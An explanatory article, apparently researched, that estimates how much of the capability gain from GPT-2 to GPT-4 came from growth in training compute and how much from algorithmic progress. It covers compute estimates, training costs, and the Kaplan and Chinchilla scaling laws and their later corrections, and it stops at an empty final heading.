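# From GPT-2 to GPT-4: how much of the gain in capability came from compute and how much from better algorithms

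## What do training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute mean?

GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released them between 2019 and 2023, and their abilities changed a great deal over that period. OpenAI later published a web page comparing sample outputs from its models on 14 prompts, one of which asks for a 50-word story about a toaster that becomes sentient. GPT-2's output doesn't mention a toaster and reads like the rules of an unrelated writing contest, with a request for a 100-word story and a remark about sustainability. A 2021 model from the GPT-3 family produced a toaster story, but it ran past 80 words and broke off mid-sentence. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 produced a complete story in exactly 50 words.

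OpenAI chose the prompts, and one story proves little, but several changes contributed to the improvement. By 2023 OpenAI was using far more computation for each model, had better methods and better-chosen training text, and had added a later stage of training in following instructions, which GPT-2 lacked. Researchers disagree about how much each change contributed. The split matters to forecasters because spending on computers and progress in methods can speed up or stall separately. It matters to policymakers because, as the research institute Epoch AI points out, fast progress in methods would let other groups train a dangerous model soon after a leading laboratory first did.

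### The four releases

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released only a much smaller version at first because it was concerned about misuse. It released the full model on 5 November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported. OpenAI first described GPT-3 in May 2020, according to Marcus and Davis's *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020).

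GPT-3.5 has no single release date. OpenAI finished training a model in the series in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022), but the name became public only at the end of November. Within one week, OpenAI released the model text-davinci-003 and the chatbot ChatGPT, which went online on 30 November (VentureBeat, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*). OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, 2023).

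Models are released some time after they are trained. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI described six months of work on the model's behaviour before release. The four years between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4 therefore overstate the time researchers had to find the methods used in GPT-4's main training run, and any yearly rate of progress depends slightly on the choice of dates.

### What happens in training

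A language model is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The formula takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

Pre-training sets the parameters. The training program feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to raise that token's probability. It repeats this for billions of tokens. For GPT-2, OpenAI used 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

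Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss is better. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its error on that token is −ln *p*, and the loss *L* is the average of this error over a body of text. Perplexity puts the loss on another scale, as *e* to the power *L*. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 every time would have a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, as if it were picking evenly among 20 candidates. GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 17.48 on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, where the previous record was 18.3. This lowered the loss per word from 2.91 to 2.86. These figures can be used to compare models only on the same text, since GPT-2's perplexity on a different standard collection was 35.76.

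Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first had people write example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. People then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

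OpenAI attributed GPT-4's capabilities mainly to pre-training and found that human feedback did not raise its exam scores. Without post-training, though, the model needed careful prompting to answer a question at all. The GPT-2 in the toaster story had only been pre-trained, so it may have failed partly because it did not treat the prompt as a request.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives a good approximation:

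training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter per token. To learn from the prediction, it then works backwards through the formula to find how a change in each part would have altered the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass that made the prediction, so it adds about four and brings the total to about 6. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

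GPT-3's training compute is 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The smallest model in the same paper was trained on the same 300 billion tokens but has only 125 million parameters, so it took about 1,400 times less compute.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that attention usually accounts for less than 10% of the total compute in the models they examined. The rule also assumes that every parameter handles every token. In Google's T5, only half the parameters handle each token, so the multiplier is 3. The largest T5 took roughly a tenth of GPT-3's compute, although it was trained on more than three times as many tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's parameter count or its number of training tokens, so the figure for its compute, thousands of times GPT-2's, is an outside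 estimate.

Compute here means the number of operations, not the money or time spent on them. A faster or cheaper chip lowers the price of 10²³ operations but doesn't change their number. Better hardware therefore counts as growth in compute when a company uses it to buy more operations, and never as progress in algorithms.

### From a shifted curve to effective compute

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of model at many sizes and plots performance against training compute, which gives a rising curve. If it then finds a better method and repeats the exercise, every level of performance takes less compute. Epoch AI illustrates this with a second curve that has the same shape but lies further to the left. The laboratory can use the better method to train an equally good model with less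 compute, or a better model with the same amount.

The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to calculate it:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute *C* and without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model that uses the same compute *C* and has the improvement.
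3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the improvement would need to match the better result.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If the plain model would need five times the compute to match the improved one, the gain is 5. This measure puts different kinds of improvement on the same scale. Nobody can say directly whether ten more points on a mathematics test are worth more than a 10% fall in perplexity, but we can ask how much extra compute each would have required.

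The third step is the hardest in practice because the larger plain model may not exist. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

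Effective compute combines the gain with the size of the training run:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

If an old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only a third of that, the gain is a factor of 3. Suppose a company adopts the new method and also makes its training run ten times larger, at 10²³ FLOP. Its effective compute is then 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 times that of the original run. The old method would have needed that much compute to match the new model.

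Because the factors multiply, researchers usually count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which add. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, counts this way throughout. A factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude, 10 is one, and 30 is about one and a half. In the example, the larger run supplies 1 of the 1.5 orders of magnitude and the better method supplies 0.5, so on this scale compute accounts for two thirds of the increase and the method for one third. Statements about the share of progress that came from algorithms usually rest on this kind of division. They describe shares of effective compute, and converting those into shares of exam marks or usefulness takes a further step.

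Effective compute is always measured relative to an older method, so the figure of 30 cannot be interpreted without knowing what the company was doing before. The measure also fits some improvements badly. Epoch AI gives the example of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can need very little compute for its abilities, so the gain looks large, especially because the usual count leaves out the compute that trained the large model. But distillation requires already having the large model, and it does not help a company at the frontier go beyond its best model.

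### Methods, data and post-training

People call quite different improvements "algorithmic". Some are better pre-training methods, which change the model's design or the way it learns. A leading example is the Transformer, the network design that all the GPT models use, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Another is a better rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between more parameters and more tokens.

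Selecting better data changes what a model learns from without changing the learning algorithm. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI used only web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the pages worth reading. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a small program to recognise pages resembling such curated text, used it to filter a much larger crawl of the web, and removed near-duplicates.

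Better network designs and cleaner training text can both reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance, and the size of the reduction doesn't show which caused it. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore tend to include both. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for this reason, and suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent gains.

Post-training and prompting act on a model that already exists. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged; the user might add a few solved examples to the request or ask for step-by-step reasoning. Whether such gains belong in effective compute is disputed. Davidson and colleagues convert them into compute-equivalent gains like any other improvement, while Aschenbrenner keeps them in a separate category, "unhobbling", because he argues that they release abilities the model already has and are hard to put on the same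 scale. The separate category seems safer. More pre-training compute tends to help on all kinds of tasks, whereas learning to use a calculator helps with sums, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one test may not match the overall benefit of five times the compute.

### The assumption behind a single number

Multiplying compute by a single efficiency figure assumes that the new curve runs parallel to the old one on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. Under this assumption, a method that saves two thirds of the compute in a small run also saves two thirds in a run a thousand times larger. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress make this assumption, and researchers often have little choice, because testing it requires training both the old and the new kind of model at many sizes.

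*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the gain is the same at every scale. It replaces the single number with a function *f*(*C*), defined so that the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. An ordinary compute-equivalent gain is the value of *f* at one chosen *C*. One number is enough if *f* is constant, but in the paper's experiments the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run.

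If *f* rises with scale, the division into shares also becomes ambiguous. Suppose the company's new method is worth a factor of 3 in the original run but a factor of 6 in a run ten times larger. Effective compute then rises 60-fold instead of 30-fold. The extra doubling requires both the new method and the larger run, so it could be credited equally well to algorithms or to compute, and the choice changes each one's share of the progress.

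## How much more compute trained GPT-4 than GPT-2?

The most widely used estimates imply that GPT-4's training run took about 5,000 times as many operations as GPT-2's. The true factor could be anywhere from 2,000 to 30,000, because OpenAI published a full calculation for GPT-3 but not for GPT-2 or GPT-4.

| Model | Central estimate (FLOP) | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ | Known size, unknown number of passes over the data |
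| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | Little doubt | OpenAI's own calculation |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ | Second-hand reports of chips and duration |

Brown and colleagues also give GPT-3's total training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations every second would have needed 3,640 days, or almost ten years, to train it.

### Two ways to estimate a run

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate the compute of other models, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*. If they know the number of parameters and tokens, they can count the operations, as in the GPT-3 calculation. Otherwise they can work from the hardware:

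training compute ≈ chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for language models. Epoch AI prefers counting operations where possible, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation.

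For some models Epoch AI has neither kind of information, so it estimates compute from benchmark scores by comparing them with the scores of models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates can't be used to study how compute affects capability, because calculating them requires assuming how the two are related. Epoch AI's GPT-4 figure doesn't have this problem because it is based on hardware and training time.

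### GPT-2: how many passes over the data?

Thomas (2026) estimates in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* that GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text come to about 10 billion tokens, at four bytes per token. One pass over that text with a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes only 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But in 2019 developers commonly ran the same text through a model many times, and each pass, or epoch, takes as much compute as the first.

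OpenAI didn't report how many epochs it trained GPT-2 for. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists the number as 20 or possibly 100, equivalent to 106 or 530 tokens per parameter. Twenty epochs imply about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 100 imply about 7 × 10²¹. *Situational Awareness* uses Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would mean about 44 passes over 10 billion tokens. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) assumes 28 billion training tokens in total, which implies a much lower 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That estimate is hard to accept because it implies only 1.4 bytes of text per token and a single pass over the data.

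The hardware gives a partial check on estimates of GPT-2's training compute. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, according to a correction quoted in a forum thread by sharemywin, *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?* Each device contains four chips. Training took seven days, according to a post by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduces. If the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their peak of about 120 trillion operations per second each, they would have done 2.8 × 10²¹ to 4.6 × 10²¹ operations in that time. That favours the higher of the two usual figures, although Karpathy gave the duration years afterwards and the thread's participants had not seen a figure for it.

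### GPT-4: leaked hardware, leaked architecture

*Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for GPT-4. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so 25,000 of them running at that speed for 95 days would do 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Utilisation of about one third reduces this to 2.1 × 10²⁵, the figure in the database.

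Varying only the duration and the utilisation within their usual ranges gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's 90% interval is wider, at 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its guide that the hardware and duration figures come from second-hand reporting. The database labels the whole entry "speculative", which allows for errors of about a factor of 30 in either direction. But that label reflects the least certain item in an entry, which may be the dataset size, so the interval is the better guide to the compute.

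The most detailed leak was *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, July 2023), which relied on unnamed sources. The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*, gives 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. If every parameter were used for every token, training would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly seven times Epoch AI's estimate.

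But the leak describes a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into separate blocks (16 of them here) and sends each token through only a few. Epoch AI's figure implies that each token passes through about 270 billion parameters, or 15% of the total, which is reasonable for this design. The two calculations are therefore consistent, but they may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

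A rival company, Inflection AI, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. It had earlier reported using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumes the newer model took at least as much compute as the older one, which would mean GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This lower bound is slightly above the central estimate and well inside the range, though Inflection may have relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

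### The ratio and its error

The table below divides the low, central and high estimates for GPT-4 by the two main estimates for GPT-2.

| | GPT-4 at 8.2 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 at 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 at 4 × 10²¹ | 2,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| GPT-2 at 1.4 × 10²¹ | 6,000 | 15,000 | 31,000 |

The range is 3.3 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, with a central figure of about 3.7. Situational Awareness gives a narrower range, 3,000 to 10,000, partly because it uses a single figure for GPT-2. The hardware evidence on GPT-2 also favours the top row. A ratio of 30,000 would require the usual figure for GPT-2 to be far too high and the one for GPT-4 far too low.

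From GPT-2 to GPT-3, compute grew by a factor of about 80 to 220, and that whole range comes from uncertainty about GPT-2's compute. The growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is less certain, at about 67-fold with a range of 26 to 140. Patel and Wong report that OpenAI had aimed for a 100-fold increase.

These figures cover final training runs only. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed attempts and smaller versions. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. The smaller models in the GPT-3 paper alone add 14% to GPT-3's training compute. If the proportion was similar for each model, including this work would barely change the ratios between them.

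### More chips, longer runs and faster arithmetic

Developers can raise training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or making each one do more per second. Epoch AI found that, among the largest training runs since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the peak speed of each chip 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, chip numbers account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models.

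The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looks similar, as far as anyone can reconstruct it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, the predecessor of the A100. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast from before GPT-4's release, assumes that each V100 performed 60 trillion operations per second. At that speed, training GPT-3 on a single chip would have taken 60,000 days. Training GPT-4 took about 2.4 million chip-days, 40 times as many, and each chip worked about 1.7 times as fast.

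On the forecast's assumption that GPT-3's run lasted about 30 days, it would have required 2,000 chips, and GPT-4's run would have used 12 times as many for three times as long. The assumed speed is nearly half the V100's peak, which may be optimistic. At 30% of peak, GPT-3 would have needed 97,000 chip-days, and chip-time would have grown about 25-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 instead of 40-fold. Either way, most of the growth in compute came from using more chips for longer.

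Part of the rise in chip speed over this period came from lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that before 2019, training programs typically stored each number in 32 bits. Using 16 bits introduces more rounding error but lets the chip move and multiply more numbers per second. Recent chips also have special circuits for multiplying blocks of 16-bit numbers. The A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit ones, 16 times as many.

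The V100 already had these circuits, and its peak of 125 trillion operations per second is also a 16-bit figure. So the A100's peak speed is 2.5 times as high at the same precision because it is a better chip. Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one, so switching to lower precision raises measured training compute even if each operation is slightly less exact.

### What the runs cost

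Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. A rough version of the calculation starts with the price of an A100, which was about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server and the network between servers roughly doubled that to about $30,000 per installed chip, so 25,000 chips come to about $770 million.

A company still owns its chips when a run ends, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value the hardware lost during the run as part of its cost. They assume hardware loses 28% of its value a year, in line with the improvement in newer chips. They estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, including electricity, and consider such estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, and the leak put GPT-4's training cost at $63 million.

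GPT-2 cost far less to train: $43,000, based on Karpathy's figures of 32 devices for seven days and the list price of $8 an hour per device. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Epoch AI's director recalls that Karpathy had earlier guessed about $100,000. Spending on the final run therefore rose roughly 400- to 1,500-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If compute rose 5,000-fold, a dollar bought about 4 to 13 times as many operations for GPT-4 as for GPT-2. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for 70% to 85% of the growth in compute, and cheaper computation accounted for the rest.

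Developing the models cost more than the final training runs alone. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for all experiments and training cost $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. Staff pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of total development costs across the four models they examined. By their count, OpenAI credited 25 contributors on GPT-3 and 284 on GPT-4.

### Why the first step took one year and the second almost three

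OpenAI announced GPT-3 only 15 months after GPT-2, and released GPT-4 another 34 months later. Training compute grew by a similar factor each time, so its growth averaged at least 30-fold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The first increase in compute was quick because GPT-2 was a small project for its time. Later in 2019, Nvidia trained a language model with 5.6 times as many parameters on 512 of its own GPUs, the type of chip it sells for this work, according to NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*. OpenAI could scale up to most of a data centre without waiting for new hardware. By May 2020, Microsoft had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 GPUs.

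There was no such reserve after GPT-3. The largest model that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) examines is Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only eight times GPT-3's compute. To train with 67 times GPT-3's compute, OpenAI needed a much larger cluster of A100s, a chip that Nvidia launched only in May 2020. The run then took three months and ended in August 2022, so the last part of the 34 months was not spent acquiring compute.

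Epoch AI's data show the same slowdown across the field. Its 2024 analysis of the ten largest language models at any given time found that growth in their compute slowed around mid-2020, to about 5 times a year from then until May 2024. By mid-2020, language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Epoch AI offers a similar explanation for an earlier slowdown among all frontier models, around 2018. It suggests that developers had been using less hardware than they could get, until runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident of this explanation, and the date of the earlier slowdown depends on which models are included.

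Training compute has grown more steadily over the longer term. For notable AI models of all kinds, it grew by 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), and Epoch AI summarises recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fits that range. Starting from GPT-3, compute would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 if it grew 4 times a year, and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it grew 5 times a year. The GPT-4 estimate falls between these two figures.

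Training compute grew by a factor of 5,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while four years of growth at 4 to 5 times a year would have multiplied it by only about 300 to 700. The remaining factor of 7 to 18 came from laboratories scaling language models up to what available hardware and budgets already allowed. A laboratory can close that gap only once, so projecting the 2019 to 2023 growth rate forward will overestimate future compute.

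## Why does more compute make a language model better?

A developer with more training compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do both. A model with more parameters can represent finer patterns in language, and more training text gives it more evidence of those patterns. The loss falls so regularly as either quantity grows that researchers can describe it with short formulas, called scaling laws. OpenAI published the first influential set for language models in January 2020, four months before it described GPT-3. Google's DeepMind revised it in March 2022, and the revision implies that GPT-3 was too large and trained on too little text for the compute OpenAI used.

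### The 2020 law: spend it on larger models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on an enlarged version of GPT-2's training data, with 23 billion tokens. They varied model size, the amount of text and compute in turn, and looked at cases where the other two weren't limiting the model. Each time the loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the quantity by ten cuts the loss by the same percentage whatever the starting point.

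| Quantity increased | Loss is proportional to | Fall in loss from doubling | Fall from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | *N*^−0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens, *D* | *D*^−0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, *C*, divided as well as possible | *C*^−0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. With about the same number of parameters, a design with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

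Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size for a compute budget *C* grows as *C*^0.73. Ten times the compute should therefore go to a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this advice looks odd beside the table, where text has the larger exponent. Kaplan and colleagues explained that larger models learn more from each token, so they need less text to reach a given loss. They therefore recommended training a very large model and stopping well before it has finished improving, at a loss about 10% above its final value.

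Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. If training text grows with compute as slowly as they advised, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The predictions cross at a loss of about 1.7 and roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's compute, though the crossing could occur at ten times more or less compute. They conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. A simpler explanation is that the advice was wrong. If text grew with the square root of compute, the data law would predict that loss falls as *C*^−0.048, and the conflict would almost disappear.

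### The Chinchilla law: grow both together

By 2021 developers were building larger models but training nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested this practice by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. For one estimate of the best model size, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. At every budget the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones used up the budget before they had been trained on enough text. The best size grew as *C*^0.49, where *C* is the compute budget. Another estimate, based on the lowest loss across all training curves, gave *C*^0.50.

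They also fitted a formula to the final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Each term has a meaning:

- *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even a perfect model can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose, so the loss never reaches zero.
- *A*/*N*^α is the penalty for limited size, the amount by which a perfectly trained model with *N* parameters would still fall short of the ideal.
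- *B*/*D*^β is the penalty for limited training, since the model sees only a sample of text and adjusts its parameters a finite number of times.

The formula determines the best way to split compute between parameters and tokens. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% fewer tokens to keep compute the same. The size penalty shrinks by about α%, and the training penalty grows by about β%. At the best split, these two changes cancel, so α × *A*/*N*^α equals β × *B*/*D*^β. Because α and β are similar, the two sides stay equal only if parameters and tokens grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best split has about 3.2 times as many of each.

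GPT-3 was far from this balance. The table puts its actual split through the formula, alongside a 50-billion-parameter model that uses the same compute.

| | GPT-3's split | Smaller model, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 50 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Ideal loss, *E* | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Training penalty | 0.25 | 0.18 |
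| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.96 |

GPT-3's training penalty is four times its size penalty. Training a smaller model on more text adds 0.03 to the size penalty but takes 0.07 off the training penalty.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0%. They had also changed the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, and slightly altered the mix of text, so the new split between parameters and tokens may not explain the whole improvement. In a smaller, cleaner test, they trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 2.8 billion parameters, the size their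 law recommended, and the other had 4.7 billion, the size the 2020 law recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why the two laws disagreed

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 has a very large effect when compute grows by many orders of magnitude. For a 5,000-fold increase in compute, about the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the model should be 500 times larger and trained on 10 times as much text under the 2020 law. Under the Chinchilla law, model size and training text should each grow about 70-fold.

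Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run, which is called the warm-up, and lower it towards the end. The 2020 experiments used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the learning rate had come down. This made training on less text look worse than it was.

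That explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its suspected faults one after another, using over 900 training runs on two text datasets.

| Set-up | Best model size grows as *C* to the power |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Compute of the last layer counted | 0.70 to 0.71 |
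| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered on a schedule fitted to each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, optimiser tuned for each model size | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then corrected it for the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights.

The largest correction concerns what the 2020 study counted as part of the model. It left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers, and the last layer, which turns the final numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out the last layer omits roughly 10% of the compute in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained but about 90% in the smallest. Because the omitted share shrinks as models grow, the counted size rises faster than the true size, and the exponent comes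 out too high.

The warm-up was also too long for small models. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than some of them needed for their whole training. The extra text they used to finish it made the need for text seem to grow slowly with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed fitting the schedule to each run, but this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) also traces the error to small models, but it starts from the Chinchilla formula. Pearce and Song used the formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes in the 2020 study, then left the embedding parameters out of the count. A power law fitted to those curves had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Unlike Porian and colleagues, they give the warm-up no role. Porian and colleagues note that each fault fades as models grow, so the 2020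 advice was least reliable for its most important use, extrapolating to models the size of GPT-3. OpenAI did not follow the advice exactly, since for GPT-3's compute the fitted law recommends roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 has.

### What a replication corrected

The Chinchilla paper also had an error in the constants of its formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the Chinchilla paper's charts. Their values were noticeably different: *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

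The published constants had two faults. The paper's text rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the training penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original team also confirmed that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This early stop explains why the error range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

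The correction makes the paper more consistent. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the other two methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The refitted formula also gives about 20. With GPT-3's compute, the optimum under this formula is 53 billion parameters and about 1 trillion tokens, close to the smaller model in the example.

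But with the corrected constants, the predicted loss in the GPT-3 example falls only from 2.009 to 1.992, a drop of 0.017 instead of 0.042. Even so, a balanced run would match GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60% of GPT-3's compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a larger saving, 3.7-fold, at 2023 levels of compute.

Later studies support the general rule more than the exact formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, yet the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the formula fits poorly compared with standard machine-learning methods and has no theoretical basis.

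Part of the problem is that the formula adds the two penalties as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Skaling* that increasing parameters and text together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects suggest. The formula's errors reach several percent in the most unbalanced runs. GPT-3 was also unbalanced, with only 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the formula predicts that rebalancing it would lower the loss by less than 1%, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Direct comparisons between trained models are stronger evidence that a smaller model would have done better.

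The best ratio at the largest scales is also unsettled. Besiroglu and colleagues find that their data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP. Videau and colleagues propose an alternative formula that eventually differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. Developers now often train smaller models on more text than the best ratio would imply, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

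### Each tenfold increase buys less

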